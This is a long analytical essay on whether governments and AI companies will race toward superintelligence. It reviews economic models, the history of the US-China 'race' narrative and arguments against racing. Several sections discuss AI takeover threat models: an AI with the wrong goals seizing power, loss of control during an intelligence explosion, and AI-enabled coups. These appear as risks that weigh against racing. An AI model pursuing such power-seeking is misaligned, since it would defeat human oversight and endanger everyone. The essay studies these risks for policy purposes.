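Companies may race even if countries do not. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models three AI laboratories competing for commercial leadership. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of winning, but shares the added risk of catastrophe with the other two. In the model, competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field, with a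 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

Gan finds that without the contest for leadership, over 90% of the difference in risk would disappear, even if each laboratory still ignored the danger to the others. The contest explains less if the starting risk is lower or if Gan removes the two causes in the opposite order. The numbers are illustrative because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the contest to reproduce the assumed speed. Using a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that when enough firms compete, they race to AGI even though each expects to lose by reaching it.

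A company has little reason to slow down alone, so a government would have to impose the same rule on every company. But a government that values the boom and hears from the companies' lobbyists has reasons not to. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before, because each would still gain as much from speeding up.

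### Does the inventor get the benefit?

Economic motives would make countries race only if the first to build superintelligence gained much more than those that got it later. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks history suggests that the first would not have such an advantage. He argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook its rivals partly because it had many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use.

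Ding applies this to AI in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter ChinAI. Anthropic had argued that a government with a new model could deploy its military capabilities "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that general-purpose technologies spread far more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would pull ahead if its models were as good as America's. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate.

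If Ding is right, a government that wants its country to be rich should help hospitals and factories use AI that already exists, as China's industrial policy aims to do. Being six months late to superintelligence would hardly matter if the benefits took 30 years to arrive. But this doesn't give governments a reason to stop AI companies, and a government that wants AI in every factory may be reluctant to restrict the firms it needs to supply it.

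Fear of being cut off by foreign suppliers also gives a government a reason to pay for chip factories and for models good enough for its own businesses. The government could later use the chips to train a superintelligence, but it doesn't need one to be independent. Ding warns that American restrictions on chip exports could speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. Ding also points out that the American company Perplexity lets subscribers use a Chinese model, so the two countries' AI industries are already hard to separate.

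### If AI automates research

People had to improve and install every technology Ding studied, but AI might eventually do much of that work itself. Ding accepts that this could make AI different, but thinks organisations would still take time to adapt. He cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. A whole economy or army would have far more to reorganise. One reader replied that Ding was not taking seriously how quickly AI might improve. The experiment is weak evidence about AI that could fix its own mistakes and plan the reorganisation.

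*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains how such AI could turn an early economic lead into a permanent one. Today extra output does not quickly create extra workers. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so larger economies might grow faster. If growth rates were proportional to size, a country that started twice as large as another, growing at first by 2% a year while the other grew by 1%, would be three times as large after 25 years and 51 times as large after 49. Forethought presents this tentatively and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

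Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because the other countries could pool their economies and grow faster together. The leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them all, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

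But other countries could still keep up by copying. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and German firms, for example, would use those services to build better robots in German factories. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and make the country poorer for a while. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A government that mainly wanted wealth would have little reason to do this.

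### Building or permitting?

Economic motives give little support to the claim that states would build superintelligent AI themselves. Companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so a government that wants growth can let them continue and tax the results. A government might take over development to stop rivals from catching up, but its motive would then be power more than wealth.

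The same motives give governments strong reasons to leave companies alone, as the permitting claim predicts. But most of these reasons would exist without rivalry, which is the cause under that claim. The exception is the fear of losing markets to foreign companies or depending on them, and that rivalry is commercial rather than military. A treaty between the United States and China could therefore remove each side's fear of the other and still fail, because both governments would have to accept slower growth and lower share prices at home.

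Still, governments sometimes accept large economic losses. Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is more than six times what Furman thinks the AI boom has added to GDP so far, although a ban on superintelligence could also mean giving up decades of future growth. Governments acted in the pandemic when people were already dying, whereas with superintelligence they would have to act on a warning.

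## The case that the claim is naive about states

The argument that rivalry would make governments keep pursuing superintelligence assumes that they understand what it could do and act on that understanding. Critics call this naive. They argue that leaders have treated superintelligence as science fiction and pursued nearer goals, while the agencies beneath them want different things. They also argue that AI has no finish line to race towards, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials who benefit from it.

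### What leaders believe

A commentator for the Daily Caller News Foundation, an American news service, wrote in 2026 that the White House and China's Politburo "are not SuperAI believers like AI CEOs". Some American officials agree. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, when he was President Trump's AI adviser, described winning the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country could win that contest for customers without superintelligence.

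By contrast, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several of President Biden's officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Reporters from the news site Axios wrote that they had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". They believed much of what Aschenbrenner does, but their main response was to restrict China's access to advanced chips, not to start a government project to build AGI. Leaders who take the technology seriously may therefore prefer to slow a rival down and let companies build AGI.

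By autumn 2026 the Trump administration was also using the word "superintelligence", but this is weak evidence that it had changed its mind, because the White House now uses the word to mean artificial intelligence in general, according to Liu and Widder (2026) in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. In September Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. When reporters asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way.

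That answer suggests a president can want to beat China at AI without worrying much about superintelligence. Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence is therefore evidence against only the building claim. Even that evidence holds only for now, because leaders can change their minds much faster than they can build a chip factory.

### Divided governments

Even a president who believed in superintelligence would need money from Congress, cooperation from several agencies and enough time in office to pursue it. American policy on AI does not seem to have had a single aim. In 2025 the Trump administration angered many of Washington's national security experts by resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China (*Great Power Antinomies*, Phenomenal World, 2025). It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues infer that the government has not consistently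 adopted a racing posture, since a country racing to superintelligence would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips. They also note that in early 2025 the administration's cost-cutters targeted all federal employees still on probation, including most of those working on AI.

Then in May 2026 Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI on the day it was due. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #170* that Sacks and others intervened to stop it. Sacks had left his White House post two months earlier.

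These divisions make a crash programme less likely, because many people have to agree to it and keep paying for it. But they also make it easier for companies to keep developing AI, because a few well-placed people can block a restriction. Some restrictions still pass. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress considered the ban and did not enact it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed safety laws. These require companies to publish safety plans, report accidents and, in Illinois, hire outside auditors, but they do not forbid companies to build superintelligence.

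### A race without a finish line

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares AI to the space race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the website Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that AI has no equivalent to planting a flag on the Moon. They argue that countries will keep adding military capabilities, and that each advantage will last only until the other side catches up. To win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted for good. Arbel and Tokson think officials who mean this by "winning" should say so.

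They expect leads to be short because knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods mostly secret, but the release showed everyone else that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities. Companies can also train a model on a competitor's answers. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this with its models, using more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

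Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where rivals have to reproduce factories and skills as well as ideas. They think AI is different, but they also expect hardware and industrial capacity to be its ultimate bottlenecks. If so, America's lead in computing power could last longer than its lead in ideas.

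Arbel and Tokson accept one possible exception to the rule of short leads, which is AI that improves itself. Suppose two countries' AI doubles in capability every month once it starts improving itself, and one country starts four months after the other. The leader's AI stays 16 times as capable for as long as the doubling lasts. But if the monthly gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the leader is only about 1% ahead eight months after it started. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, and think competitors would soon catch up.

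Scott Alexander agrees in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that only a sudden takeoff would give the race a finish line. He adds that everyone he knows who expects such a takeoff also expects disaster, because nobody would have time to fix the AI at one level before it reached the next. A contributor to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that AI could become superintelligent but doubts that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Unless that advantage took effect immediately, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

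This is a good argument against calling the contest a race, but governments can fear falling behind even without a finish line. Arbel and Tokson accept that new weapons can bring a temporary advantage in battle, and a general who may have to fight then cannot ignore it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to put AI into many of their systems and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue the goals people intend. He could do this without believing in superintelligence. Two states that each kept trying to stay slightly ahead could build superintelligence step by step, without either having set out to do so.

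The spread of AI knowledge between countries is also only partly reassuring. Arbel and Tokson write that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have something comparable. If they are right, companies in one country could bring superintelligence to both.

### Who promoted the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes the strongest attack on the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In the central passage, reproduced by Amadori and colleagues, he argues that the story of an American-Chinese race for dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. A race needs at least two participants, and he finds that almost no one outside the West promotes the strong version of the story. Many of its prominent promoters stand to gain through investments, looser regulation or influence. He argues that the race to AGI that does exist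 is among companies, most of them American.

In *When the chips are down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how technology companies have used the story to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which sets out much of the evidence. It draws on newspaper advertisements, company white papers, testimony to Congress, submissions to the White House, campaigns against particular bills and political donations. These are some of the clearest examples:

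| Year | Who | Message about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Limits on technology such as facial recognition would put America behind | Lighter regulation |
| 2023 | The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay | "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" | No safety regulation |
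| 2024 | A website funded by Andreessen's firm | A safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of SB 1047, which would have made Californian companies test powerful models before release |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a full-page advertisement | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan from the new president |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Chinese AI would be "autocratic, authoritarian" | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
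| 2025 | The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | State laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead" | No patchwork of state laws |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission and used it to support every proposal. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

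In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), Grace Werner recalls that the leading laboratories first presented AI as a benefit to all humanity and discussed the dangers of the technology itself. From about 2022 they spoke increasingly of a contest between nations, in which the danger was that China would win. Google had promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, but quietly dropped the pledge and wrote in 2025 that "democracies should lead". Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 while courting the Chinese government, and two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors.

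But Altman approached the intelligence officials in 2017, when OpenAI's public message was still about benefiting everyone. At least in OpenAI's case, the private argument came before the public one. One official later concluded that Altman's claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies have used the narrative of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, the chipmaker, calls such limits "misguided" and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat to argue for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent more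 than a hundred times as much on capital projects in 2024, though not all of it on AI. The race narrative brought the companies customers and political support, but it did not lead the government to build superintelligence.

Companies clearly promoted the story, but it is less clear how much officials' fears depended on that promotion. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence officials noticed it without much prompting. Some people who influenced the Biden administration were also worried about catastrophe rather than profits. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded two of the research groups that appear to have shaped official thinking. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

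Officials themselves have also exaggerated. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a crash programme in 2024, partly because it said China was racing to AGI. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that China's 2017 plan set a target for an AI industry worth about $190 billion by 2030. That is less than a quarter of one forecast of the world market, and looks more like ordinary industrial policy than a bid for dominance. A plan from 2017 cannot show what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, but the commission needed better evidence than this to claim they were racing.

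### The race as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that this belief assumes that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that regulation greatly slows companies, and that moving faster makes the country safer overall. He disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If every country acts on the same belief, all of them drop their safeguards and none gains a lasting lead.

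The argument has been popular with politicians of both parties. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that America would beat China through innovation and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Democrats have generally wanted more safeguards, but they also describe AI as a contest that America must win. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a recurring belief, "AI nationalism", that American companies advance the country's values and interests by building AI. Abiri thinks something comparable happens in Beijing, though he has to infer motives there from public statements and rule changes.

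All this is better evidence for the permitting claim than anything the West Point cadets said, because these politicians had real decisions to make. But it does not show that rivalry caused those decisions. A senator who dislikes regulation anyway, or whose donors do, may mention China because the argument works. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything "can get it done".

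The autumn of 2026 offers a partial test, because some of the companies' leaders had changed their message. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement signed by leading scientists at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, who asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, answered that the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

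Johnson may have believed in the danger from China, or other companies and investors may have persuaded him, but he was not simply passing on what those three men wanted. Either way, the argument had become common enough in Washington to persist after some of the people who had done most to spread it changed their minds.

### Sincere and self-serving

A company can profit from a warning and still believe it. Werner thinks that defence firms and their investors care mainly about money, but finds that the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and Transformer reports that it now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. This gives him a financial interest in being believed, but someone who expected an enormous AI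 boom would also invest in it.

American companies' warnings about China could be true even if greed motivates them. Companies that sell missiles have an obvious interest in saying that an enemy is arming, and sometimes they are right, but during the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the Soviet Union was far behind the United States. The motives of American companies are a good reason to check what they say about China, but only evidence from China can settle whether it is true.

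### How a false story could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous, partly because states may act on it. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race could create a security dilemma, in which each country takes the other's response as proof that they were already racing.

Liu and Widder found part of this cycle when they compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. The company trained its R1 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under American export controls. Each government could use DeepSeek's success with these chips to justify going further. American officials took it as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as evidence that the controls had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese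 firms to innovate.

The story of a race can also weaken people who might have prevented one. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which begins with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that talk of a race is deepening mistrust between the two countries.

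So far China has reacted more visibly to American actions than to American statements. Werner lists China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips, and a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, announced in May 2024. Both followed American export controls. They look like moves in a security dilemma over chips, and a country might make them whether or not it wanted superintelligence. This would become a race to superintelligence only if Chinese leaders also accepted the American view that whoever gets it first will dominate. Werner thinks they might then race to catch up, or try to stop everyone from building it by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, perhaps by attacking Taiwan.

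A false story about a race could still cause one, so calling the story false is an awkward reply to people who expect a race. Critics who warn of this accept that governments may respond to fear of a rival, which is the core of the argument they call naive. They differ from the people who expect a race mainly in thinking that people can still stop spreading the fear.

### A race under way and a race that could start

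The objection is strongest against the claim that the American and Chinese governments are already racing to build superintelligence. A government in such a race would not sell its rival advanced chips, lose most of its own AI staff and leave nearly all the spending to companies. But a race could still start later. Officials could come to believe in superintelligence after a frightening demonstration, and an emergency could unite agencies that normally obstruct each other.

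The objection weakens the permitting claim even less. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is among mostly American companies, they can continue it while governments are sceptical, divided or distracted. Rivalry would then explain less of the outcome than the claim supposes, but the companies would still be free to build superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson hope that officials who stop thinking of AI as a race will regulate it as they do drugs or cars, by weighing harms against benefits. That could produce much stricter safety rules but not necessarily a ban, because expected growth, tax revenue and share prices would all count as benefits.

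## The case that no state would gain by racing

Suppose the American and Chinese governments both believed that superintelligence was possible and that its first owner could dominate the world. People who expect a race think each government would hurry to build it. Some critics think the same beliefs should stop them, because a government that understood superintelligence would see that it might lose control of the machine, and that its rivals might attack before the machine was ready.

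### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument most fully in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the assumptions of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They then work out what else would have to be true if those assumptions held.

Racing to build superintelligence would be worthwhile only if it increased a country's military power very suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual gains. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state trying to build such a powerful machine would have to survive three dangers, one after another.

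Before it finished, it might have to fight a war. If Chinese leaders thought an American project would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they could accept permanent subordination or try to stop the project. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might gamble on a cyberattack or a limited strike against data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and none of them helps the case for racing:

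- China might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race.
- The project might stay secret, but its data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the two countries would be almost level, with no time to spare for safety.

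Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will not start a war over it, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Advocates of racing cannot rely on the first reason, because they assume that leaders take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues also think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

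A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control, but argue that the assumptions behind a race make losing control both worse and more likely. An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower America's. If it improved fast enough to leave every rival behind, its makers would have little time to develop new safeguards when the old ones stopped working. This part of their argument is the hardest to rebut because it does not depend on how China reacts. But the risk could rise and still be small, and a government that thought racing raised it from 0.1% to 0.5% might well go ahead.

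Even an obedient superintelligence could destroy the political system that built it. The few people controlling it would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over foreign states, so a coup would be much easier. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, adds that one corrupt official or a sophisticated hack could be enough to turn the United States into an autocracy. Citizens have good reason to fear this, but a president may fear it less, expecting to be among those in control. Chinese leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, though they might worry about a rival faction.

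The dangers come in sequence, so a state could have fairly good odds of surviving each one but poor odds of surviving them all. For example, a hypothetical 70% chance of surviving each of the three dangers would mean only a 34% chance of surviving all three.

### Racing when speed does not pay

Many companies are hurrying to build more powerful AI, and some politicians urge them on. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, thinks this is weaker evidence than it seems that racing benefits those who race. She imagines chess champions playing each other fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but that is a bad strategy for winning a prize.

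She compares AI developers to cities racing to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and nobody has looked inside. Seeing other cities do this is not a good enough reason for a city to want the biggest horse in its own square.

Grace thinks people use the idea of a race to justify taking large risks with other people's lives and to avoid trying to coordinate with rivals. Neither excuse is valid unless the incentives actually reward speed, even if other people are hurrying.

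Whether a state gains by racing depends partly on the chance of disaster. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) contrasts an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, with a "suicide race", in which building the weapon kills everyone. Nobody has a reason to build in a suicide race, even if a rival is about to, so countries that understood the facts would hold back without a treaty. When the risk is somewhere in between, each side may want to build only if the other does.

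Grace's friends reply that it is worth racing against a rival who is going to build superintelligence anyway, even if the race would probably kill everyone, because so much would depend on who won if people survived. Grace asks whether foreign values would be much worse than local ones. She also points out that a state could put its effort into safety, which would make its rival's AI safer too. In one of her models, this is the better choice even if the rival is racing and puts no effort into safety. But she says that her models are flawed and that small changes in the assumptions can change the answer. Her argument shows that racing is not obviously rational, but leaves open whether it is sometimes rational.

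### What racing has to assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and a rival is already racing or is likely to.

They write about AGI, but apply the argument to any AI powerful enough to bring such an advantage.

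Their definition of racing includes refusing to regulate AI companies for fear of slowing them down, so their argument applies to a government that lets companies build superintelligence to stay ahead of a rival, as well as to one that builds it itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing would be too dangerous even if all four assumptions were true. They list five possible catastrophes. An AI with the wrong goals could seize power. People could use an obedient AI to dominate the world. A frightened rival could start a war to prevent this. A series of rapid changes could weaken institutions until they collapsed together. Or people could hand over more and more decisions to AI, each for a sensible reason, until they no longer governed themselves. Teaching AI to do what its users want would address only the first catastrophe, and might make deliberate misuse more likely.

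Racing would also make safety research less useful. Tests for dangerous behaviour achieve little if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them. And if a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI.

Advocates of speed answer that researchers learn most about safety from the newest models, and that AI may eventually do much of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit, but faster AI research would not speed up everything else. Governments would still need time to pass laws and negotiate with rivals.

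They also question whether a small lead would be decisive. For example, a country might need to be 15 generations of AI ahead, while advocates of racing imagine that one is enough. An intelligence explosion could create such a lead, but it would also make the AI harder to control, and a government gains no advantage from AI it does not control.

Their argument has one large gap, which they acknowledge. They do not say whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They consider this unrealistic because holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and racing may convince the rival to do the same.

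Advocates of racing do not accept that China is so easily influenced. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a ban in one country would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the think tank cited a superintelligence plan from Alibaba's chief executive, with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is weak evidence that the Chinese government would race whatever the United States did, but a worried American official might not distinguish the company's plans from the government's.

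### Better dead than Red

States might race to build superintelligence even if none of them would gain by it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose an American crash programme to build it and think a race would endanger every country. But they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the communists would be worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that the same reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

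Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. Some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times higher. They quote Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which is almost the reverse of the Cold War slogan "better dead than red."

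Presidents have accepted much greater dangers than Compton would. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, but still confronted the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues think the United States might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But Kennedy could bargain and back down as the crisis unfolded, whereas people might have no chance to correct a mistake with superintelligence.

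A government may build superintelligence even if it does not prefer death to defeat. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. In this example, American leaders consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, whether or not China can control it. Since 10% is less than 20%, a government that only wants its country to survive will build it.

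The example leaves out the risk of war and the possibility of an agreement, either of which could change the result. If building superintelligence also carried a 12% chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 21%, and the United States should hold back. It should also hold back if an agreement could cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to 5%. Katzke and Futerman think that both countries would prefer such an agreement to a race, and that each would therefore build only if it expected the other to.

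### Governments that think the risk is low

Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people let AI take over AI research at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". A government that believed this would have little reason to go ahead. But officials can choose which experts to believe. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. Those figures are alarming, but they also mean that a president who wanted a lower estimate could find many researchers who would give one.

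A government may also be more willing to take risks if it expects to win. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) accepts that a likely winner might prefer a race to an agreement to share the gains. It argues, however, that a hasty winner would face the same risk of losing control as anyone else, and that nobody can know in advance who will win. The first argument is stronger. The United States has so much more computing power than China that its leaders might reasonably expect to win, but computing power would not give them control of the resulting AI.

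According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), standard economic theory says that competitors should wait when a mistake would be very damaging and hard to reverse. Yet AI developers have cut back on safety to stop rivals from getting ahead. The paper's examples include safety researchers who left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority. But companies may tolerate more risk than governments because their investors and researchers stand to gain so much. Grace wrote in *Time* in 2023 that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to people at those companies who want fame and fortune.

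### The least cautious decides

In the same article, Grace describes a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. If the ice breaks, they all fall in, but everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. One person still thinks of sprinting, reasoning that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

Rendall and colleagues call a similar problem the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors can each do something dangerous, the least cautious one decides whether it happens. Suppose superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and ten governments or companies that could build it each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will build it. With only two developers, the chance is 19%. Sharing evidence might lower these figures by helping an overconfident developer see its mistake,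 but secrecy during a race would make sharing harder.

A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. Few of them could have afforded the computing power that leading laboratories now use, so the number of relevant projects today is much smaller, though better algorithms could raise it.

Understanding the danger may not be enough to prevent a race, because nearly everyone would have to understand it. A government can restrain reckless companies at home, but not companies abroad.

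### Can a lead pay for safety?

Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives the leader time for safety work holds only if the leader uses the time that way. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. It has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the right goals.

Katzke and Futerman's argument creates a dilemma for Aschenbrenner's supporters. If China is far behind, it has a strong reason to attack and destroy the American lead, and if it is close behind, the United States has no time to spare. Their best reply is that China would not dare attack a nuclear power. They may be right, but they would then be relying on nuclear deterrence to protect a project meant to overcome it.

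### What each side has to believe

Roussel and colleagues model a choice between racing and pausing. They find that a pause can serve each state's own interests if losing control would be harmful enough compared with the benefits of winning. A pause becomes more attractive if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. But the leading country may want to pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues stress that governments will act on how harmful they think a loss of control would be, which may be very different from how harmful it would actually be.

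To accept the case against racing, a leader would have to believe that even a careful project might well lose control of superintelligence, and that losing control would be about as bad as defeat by a rival, or worse. Those beliefs would be enough if loss of control seemed almost certain. If it seemed only moderately likely, the leader would also have to believe that the rival would probably hold back too, or that racing would do little to stop the rival.

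Racing would make sense to a leader only if they believed that the rival was likely to build superintelligence anyway, that coming second would be a disaster, and that their own country could build it first without losing control of it or provoking a ruinous attack. If Katzke and Futerman are right, it is hard to hold all three beliefs consistently.

A leader could let companies build superintelligence without holding any of these beliefs. A company could lose control of it as easily as a government could, and a rival state might fear the company's data centres just as much, but a leader would have to take those dangers seriously before deciding to stop the company.

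## What game theory and war games predict

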